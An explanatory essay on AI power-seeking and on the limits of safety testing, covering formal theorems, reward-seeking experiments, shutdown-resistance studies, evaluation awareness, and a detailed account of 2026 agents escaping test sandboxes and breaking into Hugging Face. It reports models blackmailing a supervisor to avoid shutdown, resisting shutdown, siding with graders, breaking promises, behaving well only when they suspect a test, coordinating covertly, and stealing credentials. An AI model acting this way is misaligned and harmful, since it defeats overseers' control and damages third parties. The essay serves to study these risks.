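The calculation leaves out the risk of getting caught. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step from honest work. Taking the resource would raise this to 1.1, but there is a 5% chance that people notice and switch the agent off for good. Its expected future reward per step is then 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045, a gain of only 4.5%, which makes up for the initial loss only if γ is above about 0.96. If the chance of getting caught is more than about 9%, taking the resource is never worthwhile, however far ahead the agent looks, because a patient agent also has more to lose. A long-term goal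 therefore encourages power-seeking mainly when the agent is likely to succeed or would lose little by failing.

### A theorem about staying on

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle mathematically whether the idea of power-seeking AI merely projects human drives onto machines. They defined a state's power as the average success an agent could have from that state across many possible goals, then asked which actions are best for most goals.

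A small example shows how the result works. An agent can let itself be switched off, which leads to one final outcome, or it can stay on and then choose among three others. The four outcomes have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, in some order. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent must stay on to reach the best outcome. So if every assignment is equally likely, the best policy is to stay on in three cases out of four. If the agent could choose among a thousand outcomes by staying on, that would rise to 1,000 cases out of 1,001.

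Here, too, the horizon matters. Suppose that staying on first takes the agent through an intermediate state for one step, and that every state has its own random reward, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. An agent with γ = 0 compares only the next step's rewards, so it is as likely to choose shutdown as to stay on. In general, the chance that staying on is best is

$$P(\text{stay on}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{4}$$

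which rises steadily from 50% to 75% as the agent looks further ahead.

The theorem is much more general than this example, but it still needs strong assumptions:

- The agent acts optimally in a finite environment and can see that environment's whole state.
- The main result on shutdown applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1.
- "Most goals" means most of the ways of swapping rewards among states, with each swap counted equally.

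Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose rewards at random, but they think it may be hard to find rewards that discourage harmful power-seeking. They also say they don't yet formally understand when an agent that gains power, as they define it, takes it away from others.

Another limitation is that the model treats shutdown as the final outcome, even though the world continues afterwards. If the invoice agent's goal is accurate invoices and another copy will finish the job tomorrow, the agent loses little by being shut down tonight. The three-in-four figure is therefore not a forecast about any real agent.

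Turner later criticized using this work to predict how trained systems will behave. A policy that is optimal for a reward function may be nothing like the policy that training finds. Turner also came to think it is a mistake to treat the reward function as the system's goal, because reward is a signal that adjusts the weights during training, and the resulting system may pursue something else or nothing in particular. In a 2022 paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality and found similar tendencies in many other ways of making decisions, as long as someone could redirect them towards many different targets.

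The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argued that people had concluded too much from instrumental convergence. *Instrumental Divergence* (2025) also supposes that an agent's desires are chosen at random, and it uses decision theory to work out which choices become more likely. Gallow found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, keep the agent's desires unchanged, or allow more choices later. The last resembles what Turner and colleagues proved. But Gallow found no general bias towards gathering resources or the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the biases only weakly support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

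Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) tried to make the mathematics apply more closely to trained agents. By Thorstad's account, they assume that training could equally well have taught an agent any reward function that fits its behaviour so far. They then describe a new situation in which most of those functions reward avoiding shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered one, because it has learned something about theft. Likewise, a model that has often complied with requests to stop may well comply in a new setting. That seems right for settings that resemble the training ones, but the argument is less reassuring where staying on brings an advantage the agent never had in training.

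### Securing the reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne asked what a very capable agent would do if it maximised the reward it receives. They analysed this case rather than averaging over random goals.

They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly measures how well the world is going. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. After a while, two hypotheses fit the agent's experience equally well: its reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera reads. The agent can test this by putting a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward goes up, it has learned that it can get the maximum reward whatever happens to the world, as long as nobody removes the card.

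From then on, anyone who might remove the card threatens the agent's reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that the agent could always do more to make an interruption less likely. This could eventually lead it to compete with people for energy and materials.

The value of that extra security depends on γ. Suppose the agent receives 1 per step, with a 1% chance at each step that someone ends the arrangement. Without discounting, it expects 100 steps of reward. Halving the chance of interruption doubles this to 200, and halving it again gives 400. With γ = 0.9, the first halving raises the value only from about 9.2 to 9.6. An agent that cares mostly about the next few steps would have little reason to devote much effort to defence.

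The paper lists six assumptions. The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as a person does, and it acts sensibly on the value of learning more. It has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis its designers had in mind, and it loses little by testing which hypothesis is right. An agent with enough ways to act can probably achieve anything that theory can't rule out. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent in any winnable game, and the opponents here would be people trying to keep control.

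Cohen and colleagues extended the argument in 2024 to long-term planning agents, which rank plans by their long-run effect on a goal. If people can withhold reward from such an agent, it has a strong incentive to take that power away from them when it can. This is the main reason Cohen and colleagues propose a ban.

The argument's weakest point, at least for today's systems, is an unlisted assumption that the agent maximises reward over the long run. A trained language model may not maximise anything. Most of its habits come from human text. Reinforcement learning strengthens some of them, but it scores each attempt at a task separately, and nothing that happens after an attempt ends can affect the score. So this training doesn't directly encourage the model to care about reward next year. It also can't strengthen behaviour that the model never tries. For example, a coding model that has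 never interfered with its own scoring doesn't get rewarded for doing so, however much that would raise its score.

Whether Cohen's conclusion holds for a language model therefore depends on two empirical questions: whether training makes the model care about reward itself and, if so, over how long a period.

### Which traits training strengthens

The population-genetics model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes the selection process fairly concrete. In the training method it describes, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage is how far its score lies above the group's average. In each batch, a behaviour gains strength in proportion to how common it already is and how well it does:

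$$\Delta\theta = k \times \pi \times \bar{A}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, $\bar{A}$ is its average advantage and $k$ is a constant that depends on the training recipe.

Suppose that a cheating trick appears in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 2, while a tidy working habit appears in 40% with an advantage of 0.1. With $k$ = 1, the trick gains 0.02 per batch and the habit gains 0.04. The trick's advantage is twenty times larger, but it grows half as fast because it is so rare. If it reaches 10% of attempts, it gains 0.2 per batch and grows faster than the habit. The report found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helps predict its later behaviour, but that the prevalence of a trait can still change dramatically.

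The variety of training tasks also matters. Suppose there are a hundred kinds of task, each with its own trick, so that any one trick helps on only 1% of the tasks. Working out what the grader (the automated process that scores attempts) rewards could help on all of them. By the same formula, that general strategy could start out a hundred times rarer than any one trick and still gain as much strength per batch. *Physics of RL* explores a toy mathematical model in which more diverse training can offset a lower initial likelihood of reward-seeking.

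Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which van der Weij wrote with colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns this sort of reasoning into a measurement method. The method breaks the change in how common a trait is into the training pressures that caused it. The researchers checked it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This is a problem for developers, because they need varied training to make an agent good at long tasks in general.

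Loopholes in the training tasks make the problem worse. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports experiments with four training games, each with a loophole that a model could exploit for reward. The models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to look for them.

Selection can also favour good behaviour. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios aimed at beneficial traits improved scores on dozens of alignment benchmarks. The gains extended to subjects outside the training scenarios and persisted when testers pressured the model. Developers can therefore work against the tendencies that worry Cohen and colleagues, although a model that only seeks good scores would also do well on many of these benchmarks.

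### Evidence of reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses the famous case of a game-playing agent that learned to spin a boat in circles because this earned points. The agent was reward hacking, but it wasn't seeking reward, because it had no concept of a reward process. By contrast, a coding model that could fake a test result, but solves the problem properly because it works out that the grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking. It behaves well as long as it expects the grader to notice cheating.

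Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because a model trying to satisfy either one behaves the same way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) got around this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by training two copies of the same model to believe different things about their graders. The training used thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code while users preferred single ones, and the other copy's documents said the opposite. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader supposedly prefers, the size of the difference between them shows how far the model sides with the grader over the users.

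The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained to please one party each: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still slightly favored the grader, perhaps because that training hadn't worked very well.

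They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a training run that targeted capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their preferences between other authorities, such as users and company leadership, changed comparatively little. The rise was pronounced on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the evidence on the other two was mixed.

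A test of honesty produced a larger difference. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. Between early and late training, the rate of broken promises rose from 40% to 87% for the copy whose documents said that the grader rewards finished tasks. It fell from 24% to 9% for the copy whose documents said that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

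Højmark and colleagues also examined models that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained to cheat for reward. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model.

These are some of the best data on what reinforcement learning does to a model's aims, but they come from unfinished versions of a single older model, without the safety training that a released product gets. The effect may not be universal either. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Perhaps Olmo's training was too short or too uniform to produce it, or perhaps the method works less well on some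 models. In either case, Meinke's view that models now "pretty convergently" become reward-seekers goes further than the published experiments do. (Meinke is a co-author of both the o3 study and the Apollo framework.)

Newer models also show signs of it. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the model never mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, such unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This shows that awareness of the grader was affecting the model's behaviour, though a model can be aware of a grader without putting its approval first.

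### From reward-seeking to power-seeking

Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish between a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to serve another aim, such as avoiding changes to its goals. This distinction matters a great deal for power-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seekers as systems whose goal is reward on the current episode, the present attempt at a task. It contrasts them with schemers, which have long-term goals and behave well in training to protect those goals. Redwood Research thinks it far from certain that training will produce reward-seekers or similar systems.

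A pure episode-level reward-seeker has little to gain from power that it could use only next year. By the argument from discounting, it should therefore be less dangerous than the long-run maximiser that Cohen and colleagues describe. But a long task's episode can last for days, and the invoice agent's would be long enough for it to benefit from stolen passwords. Meinke explains the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as reward-seeking. Breaking into another company presumably never earned those models a reward in training, so Meinke thinks the pursuit of a high score carried over to a new situation. If so, models can seek access to other people's computers without having a long-term goal. A long-term goal would give an agent a further reason to keep that access after the task and defend it against people who wanted it back.

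### Shutdown experiments

Several experiments have tested whether models pursue the most basic instrumental goal, continued operation. The best known accompanied Anthropic's release of Claude 4 in 2025. As Thorstad describes it, the model had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

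Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test, which Thorstad reviews. They gave thirteen leading models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

Those models were instructed to finish the problems and had no instruction to accept shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to allow it, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the researchers gave the shutdown instruction priority over every other instruction.

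Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thought ambiguous instructions caused the resistance to shutdown. When a model is told both to solve every problem and to allow a shutdown, it may be unclear which instruction takes priority, or even what allowing the shutdown involves. The resistance disappeared when they told three leading models exactly how to comply. It also disappeared when they explained that the model was being shut down because a more capable system would replace it.

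This second result is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation, because a model with such a drive should resist most when it faces replacement. The models seem to have been trying to finish their task. This still fits the instrumental convergence thesis, which doesn't require a drive for survival and predicts that an agent will treat shutdown as an obstacle to its task. The experiments show that the models had an incentive to avoid shutdown and that a clear instruction outweighed it in nearly every model.

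Thorstad thinks these results don't justify inferring a catastrophic risk. They come from one study of one kind of task, the models were solving harmless mathematics problems, and most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. In an emergency, people would also give the agent a strong reason to stop. A proof by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) implies that, under certain conditions, an agent will try to prevent shutdown whenever it prefers the outcome it expects from staying on. Thorstad replies that an urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so a sensible agent would revise its expectations. An agent that cares about people's wishes would have another reason to comply.

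Both replies depend on what the agent cares about. A warning that people will suffer changes the plans of an agent that cares about their welfare, but an agent that only wants a high score may treat it as little more than a sign that someone is about to interrupt. Most of the models tested allowed themselves to be shut down when clearly asked to. But they had little to gain from staying on except solving a few more mathematics problems, and according to the theory, agents with much more to lose should resist the most.

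## Why testing may not show whether an agent is safe

To learn what an agent would do when the stakes are high, testers could give it a chance to escape human control. Cohen and colleagues argued in 2024 that this test can't work for a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent. Good behavior when the agent has no real chance to escape is weak evidence of what it would do with one, but if the chance is real, the agent may take it, and the testers would learn that it was unsafe only after it had escaped. Cohen and colleagues base their proposed ban largely on this dilemma.

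The dilemma fully applies only to an agent that can both recognise a staged test and do irreparable damage in a test under real conditions. Current agents can do these things only to some extent, so testing them is still informative, though it isn't clear how informative.

### When the chance of escape is real

The danger of a real test depends on what the agent could do if it misbehaved. If the shop's administrator leaves a working payroll password where the invoice agent will find it, the worst result is probably embarrassment and a week of repairs. If an agent could copy its own weights to computers elsewhere, nobody might be able to end the test.

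Tests that give agents a real chance to do harm have so far caused only mild damage. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines leading models, ran a test with internet access deliberately left on. Nine of 43 runs affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Testers can also give a model such a chance by accident. In another AISI test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's test systems. AISI reported no damage from this attempt.

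Both tests were informative because the openings were real. The harm from such tests is probably tolerable for now, but it grows with the agent's capability, and testers can't be sure how much harm a test will do until they have run it.

### When the chance is staged

Testers can give an agent a fake opportunity to misbehave, such as a fictional server and a password that opens nothing. If the agent believes the server is real, its behavior is about as informative as it would be in a real test, and nobody gets hurt.

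Cohen acknowledged on the Center for AI Policy podcast in September 2024 that testing an agent works only as long as the agent doesn't recognise the test. But an agent that does recognise it can also work out that it has to pass to be deployed. Researchers could then have years of successful results on agents that don't recognise tests, and those results would be irrelevant to the first agents that do.

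A machine can behave differently during a test without doing any reasoning. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) uses this example to argue that the problem arises even if an AI system only acts as if it were reasoning strategically, and that tests which ignore this possibility are likely to become uninformative. Most current tests put the model in a set of situations and record what it does. *When can we trust model evaluations?* identifies the key assumption behind these tests as "no evaluation gaming."

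How much a clean result is worth depends on how likely the agent is to fall for the trick. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that an agent is unsafe, meaning that it would misuse any opening it believed in. If $q$ is the chance that such an agent believes in the staged one, then after a clean result

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{0.1(1-q)}{0.1(1-q) + 0.9}$$

The clean result lowers the probability from 10% to about 1% if $q$ = 0.9, but only to 9.6% if $q$ = 0.04. A hundred clean tests at $q$ = 0.04 would lower it to about 0.2%, but only if each test had an independent chance of fooling the agent. Tests from the same team tend to share giveaways, so an agent that recognises one test will probably recognise most of the others.

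Bad conduct is stronger evidence than good conduct, although a model may misbehave because it thinks nothing around it is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July test in simulation. Their paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommends treating bad conduct as important evidence even when a model believes this, because the models often had invalid reasons for thinking their targets were simulated.

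Testers can also give an agent real opportunities to misbehave, starting with ones too small to do harm and gradually making them larger. This should catch an agent that is careless or takes any opportunity it finds, but it may miss one that waits for a larger opportunity. Suppose an agent expects 100 units of whatever it values from carrying on normally, and loses everything if people catch it misbehaving. A small opportunity offers 10 extra units with an 80% chance of success. Taking it is worth 0.8 × 110 = 88 units, which is less than the 100 the agent expects from behaving, so it behaves. If the opportunity offers 1,000 extra units at the same odds, taking it is worth 0.8 × 1,100 = 880 units, so the agent takes it and reveals preferences it already had during the smaller test.

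The largest opportunities for an agent to misbehave are the hardest to fake. A false password is easy to plant, but a convincing imitation of a company's network, with months of email and live customers, is expensive to build. A capable agent could estimate what it would cost to stage what it sees and conclude that a very elaborate opportunity is probably real. Simulations and graded tests therefore give useful evidence about impulsive agents and small opportunities, but much less about how a calculating agent would act when given a large one.

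### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, correct or not, that it is being tested. Researchers usually find it in the reasoning a model writes before acting, though a model can also represent the possibility of a test internally without writing it down.

Good behavior in a test then has two possible explanations. The invoice agent may have left the administrator's password alone because it tends to respect limits, or because it believed the password had been planted to test it. Only the first gives much reason to expect the same behavior in ordinary use.

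In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of its conduct. Testers can therefore rarely assume that the model hadn't thought of this.

The figure doesn't show that suspicion caused the model's good behavior. Considering that it might be in a test is weaker than believing it, and the model could have behaved the same way without the thought. It also matters how often the model has the same thought during real work. If it suspected a test in 96% of tests and 90% of real jobs, its suspicion would barely distinguish the two, and any caution it caused would carry over to most real work. If it suspected a test in only 2% of real jobs, it could use its suspicion as a fairly reliable signal of when to behave.

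Apollo Research (2026) expects the problem to become harder to measure, because more capable models should be better at concealing that they recognize a test. If a future model mentioned tests less often, the tests might have become more realistic, or the model might still recognize them without writing it down.

Testers can respond by building scenarios from records of real jobs, which contain fewer of the coincidences that reveal that a test is staged. They can also suppress the model's internal representation of a test, as researchers did with the representation of a grader, and check whether the model behaves worse. If it doesn't, awareness of the test was probably not the reason for its good behavior. This method depends on finding the right representation and suppressing it without damaging the rest of the model's reasoning.

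### What the fall in sandbox-breaking shows

Anthropic's results from November 2026 show how hard good news can be to interpret. The company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, the rates were:

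| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate for Mythos 5.2 is about a thirteenth of the rate for Mythos 5, at least under these conditions, even though the newer model was better able to get out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the version in between, Mythos 5.1, says it equalled or exceeded Mythos 5 in cybersecurity tests. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Pogorelec's publication that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in searches for vulnerabilities.

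The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 means very little, because at rates this low, Anthropic would need about 60,000 scenarios per model for a difference of 0.2 percentage points to exceed its margin of error.

It is less clear why the rate fell. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. In an extreme case, if suspicion prevented violations in 92% of the scenarios, all the violations would have come from the other 8%, and the rate there would be 3.1% ÷ 0.08, or about 39%. That is the same as the rate for Mythos 5, so the model's underlying tendency wouldn't have improved.

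The overall rate can't rule out that training contributed nothing, though that would be surprising and there is no evidence for it. Anthropic could estimate training's contribution more precisely by comparing scenarios in which the model did and didn't suspect a test, or by suppressing the suspicion. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed, over the replays of the July test, about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

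Even if the improvement is entirely real, a violation rate of 3.1% is too high for an operator to leave an agent unsupervised in a weak sandbox. A company that ran a thousand such jobs a day would expect about 31 violations.

### The statistics of rare failures

A test that no agent could recognise would still have a statistical limit. If an agent fails in a share $p$ of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ runs in a row are all clean is

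$$P(\text{no failures}) = (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 1% and $n$ = 300, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So a tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1%. The rate could be far lower, but the test can't show that. A 1% rate would still produce about 10,000 failures in a million runs, a number that a widely used agent may reach quickly.

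If an agent completes $n$ test runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by $n$. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million runs without a failure.

These limits depend on the runs being independent and resembling the situations the agent will meet in use. Suppose the 300 runs are ten scenarios with 30 attempts at each, and the agent either always fails a given scenario or never does. The tester then has ten independent observations instead of 300, and the upper limit is about 26%.

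A serious failure can be so rare that a few hundred tests would probably miss it. When Anthropic searched for past break-ins, it first examined about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, or about one in 47,000 records. A random sample of 300 records would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them.

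Yet in AISI's July test, where internet access was on in every run, about one run in five went beyond what the testers had allowed. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the tests differed in their models, their tasks and the seriousness of the actions they counted. Still, the failure rate depends heavily on the situation, so a low rate in one kind of test may not predict the rate in another.

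Developers can get around the limit on test runs by searching old records, which they have already paid for. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the three known cases and a fourth that the company had found separately in August, but no others as severe. Such a search can be much larger than any set of tests, but it can find only failures that have already happened and that the reviewer recognises.

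Testers can also choose the situations most likely to cause failures, which finds problems in far fewer runs than random sampling. But if they find no failures, it is hard to estimate a failure rate from that result, because it depends on how good the testers were at searching.

### Why long tasks make this worse

Testing an agent on a two-day job costs much more than asking a chatbot a question, because the harness sends much of the earlier text again with every call. In a job with 500 calls, each call might send the model 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and return 2,000. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens in and $40 per million out. At those prices, one run would cost $440, and 300 runs would cost $132,000. The 3 million runs needed for the one-in-a-million limit would cost about $1.3 billion. Developers pay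 less to run their own models, and reusing stored text saves money, but even with a tenfold saving, testing one version of one model would cost about $130 million.

Short tests can also miss a small risk that becomes substantial on long jobs, which involve more decisions. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in one of every 10,000 decisions on average. The chance of seeing one in a test with 20 decisions is 0.2%, and the chance of seeing none in 300 such tests is 55%. On a job with 1,000 decisions, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 10%.

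The number of possible situations grows even faster. If each action can have three different results, ten actions can unfold in about 59,000 ways and twenty in about 3.5 billion. Many of the differences don't matter, but some dangerous situations arise only after a particular sequence of events. The invoice agent found the administrator's password late on the second day, when the job was nearly done and one obstacle remained. Giving it the same password in the first minute of a test would not recreate that situation.

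To save time, a tester can write the first two days' history and start the agent at the critical point. UK AISI measured how often models continue sabotage that is already under way, and found that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, did so at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6. Invented histories make such comparisons practical, but they also give the model more chances to notice something odd. AISI lists models' awareness that they are being tested and the limited number of scenarios among the weaknesses of its sabotage tests.

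### "It can't" and "it won't"

A developer can make an inability argument, which is that an agent is safe because it couldn't cause a certain harm even if it tried. If the agent could cause the harm, the developer can instead give reasons to think it won't, which is called a propensity argument.

It is easier to test whether an agent is unable to do harm than whether it is unwilling. Testers can openly ask for the harmful task in a closed environment, supply good tools and help, and even train a copy of the model to do it. The agent's motives affect the result only if it fails on purpose, and training a copy makes it harder for the model to keep doing that. A real inability also holds in situations that nobody thought to test. If an agent can't break out of a sandbox even with every encouragement, an oddly worded instruction won't lead it to do so.

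Cohen and colleagues' dilemma is about propensity, meaning what an agent would do with a real opportunity. A tester can't discover this by asking the agent to do its best, and training a copy to misbehave changes the propensity the tester wants to measure.

As agents improve, it gets harder to argue that they are safe because they lack dangerous capabilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because its results fit the trend and because Anthropic supplied some further evidence. In its November summary on Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again judged full automation of AI research unlikely, but said it was uncertain.

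The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities is also weakening in biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams planned scientific projects with the model's help. No plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which supports the claim that the model can't replace rare experts. But graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the model falls short of its higher danger threshold for biology, but asks what score would have changed it. The question is fair, because an argument from inability is convincing only if the developer says in advance what result would refute it.

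Once an agent can do the harm, its developer has to argue that it won't, or that people and safeguards will stop it if it tries. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes all of these arguments. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its conduct broadly and has gone unnoticed. The incidents in cybersecurity tests had made Anthropic less certain, and it raised its overall rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low.

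The claim that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong, a review of the current models' training, and an assessment of those models. Anthropic says each line of evidence alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely," but together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent. Evaluation awareness could make them less independent, because models that behave well only when they suspect a test could distort both the company's experience with earlier models and its assessment of current ones.

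## What happened when agents left their test environments in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that agents taking cybersecurity tests had acted against real people or companies. The testers wanted to measure what the models could do, but they also gave the models real opportunities to misbehave, mostly by accident. Cohen and colleagues considered it too dangerous to test a sufficiently capable agent by giving it such opportunities.

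In the largest case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a technical report that August, OpenAI traced the message board behind the attack to an agent that couldn't find a file.

### From a missing file to a message board

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in containers, isolated computing environments that often have no direct connection to the internet. Because agents need to install software, OpenAI ran an internal server that fetched packages for them. Many agents used this server with the same login, and nothing separated one agent's files from another's.

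On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note on the package server asking for it. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. Their shared login let every agent write to the server, so they didn't have to break in.

By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around the same time. The company now accepts that it could have responded sooner based on early signals.

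The next stage involved ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must build a working attack on a program with a known vulnerability. The agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. On 26 June, agents taking this test gained administrator access to the package server. An alert the next day led OpenAI's responders to the test and to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

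On 4 July, the agents sent the server so much traffic that it failed. Responders then found the administrator-level break-in, took the server offline and rebuilt it without the shared login. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise how significant the messages between agents were. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. That evening, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started a new message board by creating folders on the server and using the folder names as messages. It had concluded that its task was impossible because the vulnerability it was supposed to use couldn't reveal the flag, and it asked for ideas in its first message. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

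On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose internal data, including credentials for the company's own systems. By the afternoon, another agent was running commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

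Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face break-in only after agents attacked its own systems too. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found stolen key material that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used it to regain administrator access. Agents also took control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, which set off an alert. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, ten weeks after the first note about the missing file.

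### What each ability contributed

The main model was an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and didn't intend to release it.

Persistence mattered because many of the tasks could not be done as intended. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the board:

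$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

OpenAI's models rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and join the board. An agent that gave up after an hour would have failed the test and done no harm. OpenAI had given some of the models far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can buy, to measure their maximum ability.

The agents were skilled enough with tools to get out through the few services they could reach. They used the package server, which they could access to install software, as a relay to the internet. They then took over a poorly protected test environment that another organisation was renting from a cloud company, because it gave them more flexible access. Elsewhere they combined ordinary public web services in ways the services weren't designed for. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access but hadn't secured everything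 the agents could reach indirectly.

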